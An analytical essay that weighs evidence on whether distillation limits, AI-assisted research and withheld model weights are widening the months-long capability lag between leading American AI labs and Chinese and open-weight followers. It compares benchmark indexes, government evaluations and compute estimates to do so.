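# Whether Restricted Distillation, AI-Driven Research and Withheld Weights Could Widen the Gap Between AI Leaders and Followers

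## The question, the terms and the argument

A few American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and other developers match each of those models some months later. Several things could lengthen that delay. The leading companies are trying to stop rivals from training on their models' answers. They use AI to speed up their research, and they do not always release their strongest models. Some companies that used to let anyone download their models have begun to withhold new ones.

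The length of the delay matters for security and for money. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats it as preparation time, when people who defend computer systems can work with the best restricted models before similar abilities reach everybody without the same safeguards. *Open-weight models*, a running list of measurements by the research organisation Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3, a downloadable Chinese model, turned Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each. Customers who can accept slightly older capabilities also pay much less. In July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, an average test task cost $2.75 on Anthropic's Fable, $0.95 on the Chinese model Kimi K3 and $0.04 on DeepSeek's most capable system.

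### Leaders and followers

A leader, or frontier developer, is a company whose best model is at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. A follower is a company that reaches a given level after a leader does. The roles depend on the task and the date. In July 2026 Google was a leader by most accounts, yet Hindustan Times judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, better at "agentic" work than anything Google then offered. In agentic work, a model carries out a long job, such as writing a piece of software.

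"Follower" covers three overlapping groups. The most prominent group is the Chinese developers: Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), Alibaba (Qwen), Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI, which makes GLM), DeepSeek and MiniMax. American export controls restrict the chips they can buy.

Open-weight developers publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model and train it further. A closed model is available only through a service run by its developer or a partner, if at all. Publishing the weights does not make a model fully open. A September 2026 report by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, counted 16 notable open releases and found none that came with the recipe for its training data, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Not everyone who downloads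 a model has the hardware to run it, either. The files of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists 64 or more specialised chips.

These first two groups overlap but are not the same. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the American institute Ai2 and calls himself one of their biggest advocates, noted in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that every open model to cause a stir in the preceding year had come from China, whereas earlier ones had almost always been Meta's Llamas. But Epoch AI lists two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, as available only through a service, and the American company Amazon has an open-weight model, Ergo. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) placed Ergo 177 days behind the closed frontier in December 2026. A leader can also publish the weights of a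 weaker model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it released GPT-5. GPT-5 scores nine points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes for each model from many benchmarks.

The followers also include smaller firms that build on weights someone else has published, and these firms have the least control over how far behind they are. Some adapt an open model to one trade, some rent out computers to run it, and some build a product on it. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, points out that such products depend on open models continuing to improve.

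The distinction affects any claim about a widening gap. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, the best open-weight model might fall further behind and the firms that build on Qwen would suffer, but Alibaba would be as close to the leaders as before.

### How a model is made, and how a follower catches up

Training starts with pre-training. The developer has a network repeatedly predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors. Alibaba pre-trained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion of these fragments, called tokens. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge and can continue any text but makes a poor assistant.

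Post-training turns the base model into something people can use, and has two main parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects example answers and trains the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times (a maths problem with a known solution, a program that must pass certain tests), a scoring rule grades the attempts, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a large stock of tasks that a machine can grade, and computing power for all the attempts. *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, relays the scientists' finding that improvements increasingly come from work done after the initial training.

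Developers spend most of their computing power on experiments rather than on training the final model, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), because they have to find out what works before they commit to a large training run.

A follower can close the gap with a leader in five ways. It can get more computing power by buying, renting or, in some cases, smuggling chips. It can develop its own ideas, as DeepSeek did with a memory-saving design (MLA) and a reinforcement-learning method (GRPO). It can copy ideas that it learns from published papers, from staff who change employers, from gossip, or by reconstructing what a leader must have done. Economists call this spillover, meaning knowledge that the recipient gains without paying for the research behind it. It can use distillation, which means training its own model (the student) on the output of a leader's model (the teacher).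 It can also start from weights that someone else has published.

Several of these often go together. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also released smaller models made by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama on R1's outputs. This was distillation applied to published weights, with R1 as the teacher model.

Epoch AI argues that copying and distilling mainly help a follower catch up, and that a developer with little computing power has a chance to overtake the leader only through new ideas of its own. It also argues that a route narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both gain equally from the same technique, a company with a tenth of its rival's computing power still has the equivalent of a tenth.

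### Defining the gap

The question of how far followers are behind leaders has several correct answers on any given day. L(t) is the highest score that any leader's public model has reached by date t, and F(t) is the highest that any follower's has reached. Three quantities follow from these scores.

- The capability gap at date t is L(t) − F(t). It is a number of points on some scale.
- The backward-looking lag is the time since the leaders' best public model was last no better than the follower's best is now. Find the latest date s at which L(s) was no higher than F(t); the lag is t − s.
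- The forward-looking lag is the wait until a follower equals today's best. Find the first date u at which F(u) is at least L(t); the lag is u − t.

Only the backward-looking lag and the capability gap can be measured on a given day. Most people want to know the forward-looking lag, which is how long only the leaders will have a new capability, but it remains a forecast until a follower matches that capability.

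OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. On several benchmarks, o1-preview was the first closed model to pass certain scores and R1 was the first open-weight model to pass the same ones, so the lag on those thresholds is 130 days, or about 4.3 months. A graph of the lag over time can plot this figure at September 2024, to show how long o1-preview's abilities stayed exclusive, or at January 2025, to show how old a lead R1 had just closed. The graph looks different under the two conventions. Analysts who want an up-to-date figure use the follower's release date, because a graph that uses the leader's release date has to leave out leads that are still open.

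R1 scored higher than o1-preview, but OpenAI had released the full version of o1 by then. In Epoch AI's table, o1-preview has an ECI score of 135.97, R1 has 139.86, and o1, which came out in December 2024, has 142.83. By the definitions above, the capability gap was three points on the day R1 appeared. The backward-looking lag was only five to seven weeks, since no leader had a public model better than R1 until o1 arrived (the lag is a range because the table gives two December dates for o1). DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 fell just short of o1, at 142.19, and Alibaba's Qwen3 model of 25 July passed it, at 145.81, so the forward-looking lag on the day R1 appeared turned out to be about six months. In January 2025, one could reasonably have called the best open-weight model five weeks or four months behind, depending on the question, but the six-month lag became known only in July.

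The scores are also estimates, so anyone computing a lag has to decide when a follower has "caught up". The uncertainty ranges for R1 and o1, for example, overlap by several points. For the first five months of 2026, Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as level with an older leader if the model scored higher in at least 5% of recalculations from resampled data. Under this rule, the average lag was four months. Requiring the follower's central estimate to be higher than the leader's would have given a lag of six months from the same data.

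The gap can also grow in points while staying the same in months. If the leaders gain r points a month, a lag of m months is worth roughly r × m points, so faster progress widens the gap in points even if the lag in months doesn't change. A headline about a growing gap could therefore refer to either measure. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On 3 December, Raschka put the same Kimi model 93 days behind. These figures need not conflict, because one measures the gap in points and the other measures it in time.

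The comparisons so far use only public models. The internal frontier is the most capable model a developer has, released or not, and it is usually ahead of what customers can buy. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it was three points behind the best public model. OpenAI had already announced o3 but did not release it until April. The released o3 scores 147.27. If the January version was about as good, which outsiders cannot confirm, R1 was more than seven points behind the best model known to exist.

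Companies keep finished models internal for varying lengths of time. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) give 218 days between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They estimate 114 days between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the public release of Fable, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026. Followers also have unreleased models, so a fair comparison would be between the leaders' and followers' internal models, which nobody outside the companies can make. When a leader holds a model back, the gap between public models is smaller than it would have been, although the leader has lost none of its advantage.

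### The argument for a wider gap

The press version of the argument is short. According to Tom's Hardware, tighter limits on chips and a crackdown on distillation could take the Chinese lag from between three and six months to about nine. Leaving chips aside for the moment, the full case that leaders will pull away rests on five premises:

1. Followers stay close partly because they train on leaders' outputs.
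2. Leaders can cut off those outputs and still sell their models.
3. Leaders can hold back their best models without losing the race.
4. Strong open-weight models will become scarcer, and followers need them.
5. AI-driven research helps leaders more than it helps followers.

Defending Premise 1 requires showing that followers would be noticeably later without distillation, not just that distillation happens, and this depends on what they would have done instead. In February 2026 Lambert thought a large part of the catching up was probably due to constant distillation from the strongest closed models on the market. He expected this to matter less as reinforcement learning grew, because a model then learns more from its own attempts than from a teacher. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's view, places the benefit in the last and most expensive stretch, between a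 strong base model and one near the frontier. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation accounts for their gains.

Cutting off outputs (premise 2) is difficult because they are what customers pay for, and any answer can serve as training material. The leader therefore needs a defence that hinders copyists much more than customers. The obvious candidate is hiding the reasoning trace, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, since most customers want the answer and can do without the steps. OpenAI already withholds the full trace, and Tom's Hardware relays a report that DeepSeek is feeling the effect of such measures. But leaders still release final answers and the code their models write for paying users, and whether those are enough for a determined follower is an empirical question.

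A leader could avoid the problem by not selling its best model. In a discussion around a post by Parker Whitfill on the Effective Altruism Forum, the expectation is that developers will use their best models internally and release considerably weaker ones. A leader that did this would give up revenue, which pays for chips, and use by customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning has made contact with real users' work a way to improve models further, and an unreleased model has no such contact outside the company. A rival leader that released its best model would gain both the revenue and the use. Premise 3 therefore holds only if a weaker product earns enough or all the leaders hold back together. Recent releases suggest the leaders are not moving toward holding back. Cloutier and colleagues count a new model from OpenAI or Anthropic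 every 51 days on average since late 2025, compared with every 120 days in the period before.

Premise 4 combines two claims, one about the supply of open weights and one about followers' need for them. The first has some support. Epoch AI saw Alibaba moving toward closed releases and Meta moving away from open ones, though Baidu had gone the opposite way after R1. Interconnects expects Chinese open-weight developers to run short of funding, perhaps before the end of 2026, with the effect on their models showing three to nine months later. The second claim holds only for some followers. A firm that adapts other developers' weights cannot do without them. Moonshot and DeepSeek, which pre-train their own models, would lose the chance to study and build on what their peers publish, and it is much harder to estimate how many months that would set them back.

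Premise 5 is about the difference between how much AI speeds up a leader's research and how much it speeds up its followers' research, so evidence that it makes the leader's researchers faster is not enough. Followers also use AI in their research, and can rent a leader's public model or run an open one that is a few months older. Only the leader has its unreleased model and the computing power to run many copies of the best one. Epoch AI called the gains from this "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" in April 2026, but expected that to change within a few years. The leader's discoveries would also have to stay inside the company, because leaks would help followers too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has argued that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems that then help more, could entrench the American lead over China. The discussion around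 Whitfill's post includes doubts that this follows.

The premises are partly independent. The claims that followers rely on leaders' outputs and that leaders can cut them off support the conclusion only together. If followers could manage without those outputs, even a perfect defence against distillation would not widen the gap. An advantage from AI-driven research would be enough to widen the gap by itself, even if every follower went on distilling as before. One can also accept the conclusion and reject the best-known reason for it, as Lambert does in Interconnects. He expects American closed developers to draw clearly ahead, but says that changes to distillation, such as new regulation, will not decide the balance.

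Some of the premises also reinforce each other. Followers cannot learn from a model that a leader keeps internal, but the leader can still use it for research. Sequoia Capital describes a chain in which Chinese developers allegedly extract capabilities from closed Western models without authorisation, then release open weights that Western firms train further. If this description is right, a defence aimed at Chinese developers would also unintentionally affect American start-ups some months later.

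A rise in the measured lag would not be enough to confirm the argument. Cloutier and colleagues hold that the gap moves in cycles, in which a leader finds something new and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up. With each new generation, they do so in about half the time. If this is right, a wide gap in late 2026 may only be the start of another cycle. Delays caused by a shortage of chips would also lengthen the lag, even if all five premises were false. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu has delayed its release schedule because it can get fewer advanced accelerators.

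## How far followers have been behind since 2023

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models had trailed the leading models by an average of about three months, or 7 points on its Capabilities Index, since January 2023. For the first five months of 2026, it found an average lag of four months, or 8 points, which it called slightly larger than before.

The change is smaller than it looks, because the earlier average was 3.5 months before rounding (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months, or 0 to 14 points), so the two results differ by only half a month. They were also calculated differently. For the October figure, Epoch AI drew one line through the best models of any kind and another through the best open-weight models, then measured how many months apart the lines were at each score. For the May figure, it calculated for each day how long ago the leaders had been at the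 level of that day's best open-weight model, then averaged the results. The points are not quite comparable between editions either, because Epoch AI re-estimates old scores when it adds data. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 were about 6 points apart in the October edition and less than 3 apart in May.

The gap has also varied a lot around these averages. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and by Epoch AI's count it took about 14 months for an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V2, to match it. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the rating of the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. There was then no gap for a few weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

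### How 8 points can be four months

The leaders' best score rose from 135.97 (o1-preview, September 2024) to 159.35 (GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026), or nearly 15 points a year. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes more than six months, but Epoch AI reported a lag of four months.

Both figures can be correct because only the gap in months depends on Epoch AI's 5% rule for catching up, which resolves uncertainty in the follower's favor. The 8-point gap is the difference between two central estimates.

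When GPT-5.5 Pro came out on 23 April 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored 151.60, almost 8 points lower. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had been the first model to pass 151.60, on 18 November 2025, which puts the lag at just over five months. But the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, and several leading models from the winter score only two or three points above its central estimate. If the 5% rule treats Kimi K2.6 as level with those models, the lag is measured from the release of GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026 and shrinks to eleven weeks.

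Without this rule, Epoch AI gets an average of six months, and a gap of 8 points at 15 points a year also works out to about six months. So the better central estimate is that open-weight models had matched the frontier of six months earlier, and four months is closer to a lower bound. Epoch AI says even its own figure may be too small, because leading companies do not always release their best models and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

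### Public and private benchmarks

Open-weight models have been further behind on private benchmarks, whose makers keep the questions secret so that nobody can train on them. Around the middle of 2026, open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, according to a count covering nine public and eight private benchmarks.

The analysts set threshold scores on every benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model passing each threshold and the first open-weight model passing it. Few benchmarks test every model, so they discarded any threshold that an untested model would probably have passed first, changing the result substantially. They also counted each pair of models only once per benchmark. Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial judgements, and the analysts overruled some of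 them, always to include a data point. About 110 threshold crossings remained. The graph plots each one at the open-weight model's release date, with one smoothed curve through the public results and another through the private ones.

Both curves are lowest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and both have risen since. The two sets share no benchmarks, so a single faulty test cannot have caused both rises.

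The method has several weaknesses, and most of them exaggerate the gap:

- The first model over a threshold has often had a lucky run, a form of the winner's curse. Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open ones, which gives the closed side more chances to be lucky early.
- Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise to store nothing. A badly configured host can lower a model's score without anyone noticing, and this affects private benchmarks most.
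- Some of the private benchmarks are not entirely private. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and ARC-AGI's puzzles have passed through closed developers' services.
- Many of the scores from 2023 and 2024 come from the developers themselves, so the early part of the curves is less reliable.

When an open-weight model passes several thresholds at once, it ends several leads, and the lead at the lowest threshold has lasted longest. Kimi K2.5 produced a data point of about ten months in this way, although the model itself was less than ten months behind. This method therefore gives longer lags than one based only on the most recent leader a follower has matched. Most of these problems were present throughout the period, so they cast more doubt on the level of the curves than on the rise since early 2025.

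The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates Chinese models, has found a similar difference between public and private tests. In May 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5 (CAISI 2026). On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, the same model was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old.

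CAISI measures AI models' capability with a method adapted from the statistics of school exams. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. CAISI fits these values to all the results at once and gives equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its reported scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about twelve times DeepSeek's.

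| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions, public) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics, public) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software, public) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking, built from existing challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (translating programs, private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
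| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |

These results suggest two explanations for the pattern besides the usual one, which is training on published questions. First, scores on the science and mathematics tests are close to 100%, so a better model could not score much higher. Second, DeepSeek also does badly on the hacking benchmark, which CAISI built from an existing university platform, so long and difficult tasks may widen the gap whether or not the questions are secret.

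CAISI is an interested party because it is part of the US government, which restricts chip sales to the companies CAISI tests. However, it committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to rule out a faulty set-up. CAISI had also found DeepSeek's models behind the best American ones in 2025. That December, CAISI (2025) reported that Kimi K2 Thinking slightly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics contest, 93.1 to 91.8, but scored 40.0 on the hacking benchmark Cybench against GPT-5's 73.5. Kimi K2 Thinking was also behind Claude Opus 4, a model more than five months older, on hacking and software tasks.

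### Catch-up times that halve

Cloutier and colleagues report the opposite trend, and the halving they find depends on how they divide the history of AI models into eras.

They argue that no benchmark stays useful for long, because developers work on it until every good model scores near the top. They therefore use different benchmarks for each of three eras. For early scaling (2022 to 2024), they use simple word problems, short programs and general-knowledge questions. For reasoning (2024 to 2025), they use contest mathematics and expert-level questions, and for the current agentic era, they use software engineering, web research and other long tasks. On each benchmark, the era's best result counts as 100, and a model's overall score is its average across the benchmarks. The catch-up time runs from the era's first important closed model until an open-weight model equals it.

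In the first era, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Llama-2-70B scored 39.9. Llama 3.1-405B was the first open-weight model to close that gap, in July 2024. In the second era, R1 came within 12.1 points of o1-preview, and its May 2025 update closed the gap 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after six months.

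Much of the disagreement between the 17-benchmark count and Cloutier and colleagues' composite is over whether R1 caught up with o1-preview. In the benchmark count it did, after 4.3 months. In the composite it fell short, and followers took 8.5 months to catch up. A later lag of five or six months therefore means the gap widened by the first measure but narrowed by the second. Epoch AI's index supports the earlier date, because R1 beat o1-preview on it.

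The two analyses also measure different leads. Cloutier and colleagues' headline figures cover only the models that open an era. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro moved the frontier further during the reasoning era, but the trend excludes the time followers took to match them. Including later leads would also shrink the improvement since the first era. By Cloutier and colleagues' scores, DeepSeek V3 nearly matched GPT-4o, the last leading model of early scaling, about seven and a half months after GPT-4o came out. That is close to the six months GLM-5.2 took.

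Three eras give the trend only two steps, and the size of the second depends on which model marks the start of the agentic era. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because experts regard it as the first reliable agent, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on their tests. If the era starts with GPT-5.2 instead, the catch-up time falls from 8.5 months to six, well short of a halving. They also concede that developers can easily train for public benchmarks. Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on their composite, but their firm still prefers Fable for daily work.

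Their result is good evidence that followers now reproduce new kinds of ability, such as agentic coding, faster than they once did. It is weaker evidence of how far behind they are on an average day.

### Hacking, furniture and long tasks

The lag in hacking has been measured more often than the lag in any other single skill. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

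The two ends of that range come from different kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also simulates attacks on whole networks, the best known of which, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far there as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier even at release. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so their true lag may be a little shorter. It also warns that its result does not predict how soon they will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that brought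 some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen.

Other groups get similar numbers. Lyptus Research rates models by how long the hacking tasks they can handle would take a human, and it puts open models 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In the same data, the length of task that leading models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so this lag means open models can handle tasks about half as long. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the closed frontier six to seven months earlier. This is at the top of AISI's range, but the tests and the model are different, so the two results do not show that the lag grew between July and October.

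Epoch AI has also tested whether models can reason about IKEA furniture from 60 photographs taken during three builds. The top score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about seven months behind. Few developers are likely to have trained for this test, and the lag is closer to those on private benchmarks than to those on public ones.

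Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) is more favourable to open models, which Mozilla promotes. It uses data from METR, which measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Mozilla's fit to the data puts open-weight models 4.4 months behind closed models, which can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. In the same fit, task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in less than a year, but a small error in either rate would change that estimate considerably.

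### The United States and China

Comparing countries instead of licences gives similar recent results. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by an American policy group, compares the best American and Chinese models over time on Epoch AI's index. SCSP read the values from a chart by eye, and they put the American lead at about 26 points in September 2023, about 3 in January 2025 and about 9 in November 2025. Epoch AI's May 2026 scores put it at 3 points in January 2025 and just under 8 in late November 2025.

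The 26-point American lead in September 2023 depends heavily on the date chosen. Alibaba released Qwen-14B at the end of that month, and in early November the Chinese start-up 01.AI released Yi-34B, which scores 117.40, compared with 125.96 for GPT-4. By these estimates, the lead shrank to about 9 points within about two months, long before DeepSeek became famous, and was already about as wide as it would be two years later.

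SCSP also gives a later pair of scores, 163 for Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3. This 5-point lead is smaller than the one in November 2025. SCSP argues in its report for protecting the lead against Chinese firms, so it had no obvious reason to pick figures that make the lead look secure.

### Where Kimi K3 stands

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, seemed to close the gap for only a few days. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of web-page design. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all released new models.

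K3's lag at release depends almost entirely on the measure used. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated the lag on two indexes. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index. On Epoch's index, where its preliminary score was 155.5, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, or about six months when comparing long-run trend lines instead of individual models. K3 is strong at agentic work and short coding problems, which make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. On FrontierMath, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

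K3's gap with Fable 5 stayed close to 5 points, because both models' scores rose by about the same amount. SCSP later scored K3 at 158, but it also scored Fable 5 at 163, up from 160 when scaling01 wrote.

K3 did worst at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in part of the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious result an attacker can achieve, but the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leaders, although it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes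 call their assessment preliminary, and they switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do.

Press coverage tends to rely on whichever measure makes followers look closest to the leaders. In December 2026, Qian observed in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations had shown Chinese models behind throughout the previous year, while commentators kept describing China as catching up.

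### Whether the gap is growing

Nobody disputes that the gap shrank between 2023 and January 2025. For the period since then, Epoch AI's May 2026 scores can be used to time more leads than Cloutier and colleagues did. By central estimates, o1-preview led open-weight models for 4.3 months and the full o1 for a little over seven. OpenAI's o3 led for 9.4 months, until Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, though DeepSeek-V3.2 had come within a point in December. GPT-5 led for 8.4 months, until Kimi K2.6. Gemini 3 Pro led for eight months at most, since scaling01's preliminary score puts Kimi K3 above it.

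These waits more than doubled after R1 and then stopped growing. The 17-benchmark count and SCSP's move from 3 points to 9 fit that pattern, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because SCSP used Epoch AI's index and the count took nearly all its data from Epoch AI's collection of benchmark results. All three also measure the rise from R1, which followed a new kind of model unusually quickly. The same figures show a decline if the starting point is instead the 14 months that GPT-4 stayed ahead.

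Evidence from later in 2026 is mixed, but several results suggest that the gap narrowed. AISI's cyber range fell. Mozilla found a gap of 5 index points between the best open and closed models on 1 September, compared with Epoch AI's average of 8 in the spring. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported in October that the best Chinese model was 3% behind on the benchmark LiveBench, down from 9% in May and about 15% earlier in the year. LiveBench is only one test, though, and at scores of 81.1 and 83.4, a small percentage difference may correspond to a larger difference in ability. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had already described a narrowing, and put the general gap at four to eight months using other organisations' data.

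The most striking sign that the gap has widened is in Artificial Analysis's index. On 1 September the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader. By late November, Tom's Hardware reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. In between, Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index so that developers cannot train on most of the test, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Tom's Hardware notes that the new version was harder on Chinese models, and that Western companies made real progress in the same weeks. Nobody has separated the effect of the new test from the effect of that progress. If the new test accounts for most of the change, the gap on unseen questions already existed and the old index did not show it.

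The nine-month lag in Tom's Hardware is only a forecast. In the newest measurement, from 3 December, Raschka found a lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is no longer than Epoch AI's average for 2023 to 2025.

| Source | Period or date | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Jan 2023 – Oct 2025 | Best open-weight model against the frontier, index scores | 3.5 months; 7 points |
| Epoch AI | Jan – May 2026 | The same, averaged day by day | 4 months (6 by central estimates); 8 points |
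| 17-benchmark count | To mid-2026 | First open against first closed model past each threshold | 4–6 months public, 8–10 private |
| Cloutier and colleagues | 2022 – Aug 2026 | Time to match the first closed model of each era | 8.5 months (reasoning); 4.8 and 6 (agentic) |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months (6–10 in 2025) |
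| The Decoder | 2026 | Hacking, by length of task (Lyptus Research) | 5.7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task; index scores on 1 September | 4.4 months; 5 points |
| SCSP | Sept 2023, Jan 2025, Nov 2025 | Best American against best Chinese model | About 26, 3 and 9 points |
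| SCSP | 2026 | Claude Fable 5 against Kimi K3 | 5 points |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis; on Epoch AI's index | 1.2–1.6 months; 4.4–5.3 months |
| The Business Times | October 2026 | Best Chinese model on LiveBench | 3% |
| Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on the rebuilt Artificial Analysis index | 18 points |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro; Amazon Ergo | 93 days; 177 days |

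There is fairly good evidence that the gap between leaders and followers widened between January 2025 and early 2026. It is not established that the gap kept widening through 2026, and the results that come closest to showing this are based on a test that changed partway through. The time followers take to match Claude Mythos Preview may provide a clearer answer. scaling01 estimates that it would score about 161 on Epoch AI's index as it stood in July, and that Chinese models would reach that score between late December 2026 and early March 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro may already have reached it, if Raschka's figure of 93 days also holds on that index. But if no follower reaches it before the second half of January 2027, the wait will be longer than it was for o3, and the longest since GPT-4.

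## Compute and copied ideas as causes of the gap

A developer with less computing power (compute) trains smaller models, tries fewer ideas and serves fewer customers, so a shortage of chips alone can lengthen its lag behind the leaders. One has to check whether the leaders have increased their lead in chips before attributing a wider gap to restricted distillation, automated research or withheld weights.

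Leading AI developers already have far more compute than followers. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI outspent them by even more. Most of a developer's compute goes to experiments, so comparing finished models misses part of the followers' disadvantage. A follower may have enough compute for one large training run but not for the failed trials needed to learn what to train.

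Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures compute in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same combined computing power. Its central estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic. OpenAI's compute had grown about 17-fold in two years. Roughly half of it went to research and training in 2025, and the rest served customers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of all the compute in the country. This implies a national total of around two million, so OpenAI alone had nearly as much compute as every company and university in China combined, excluding what Chinese companies rented abroad.

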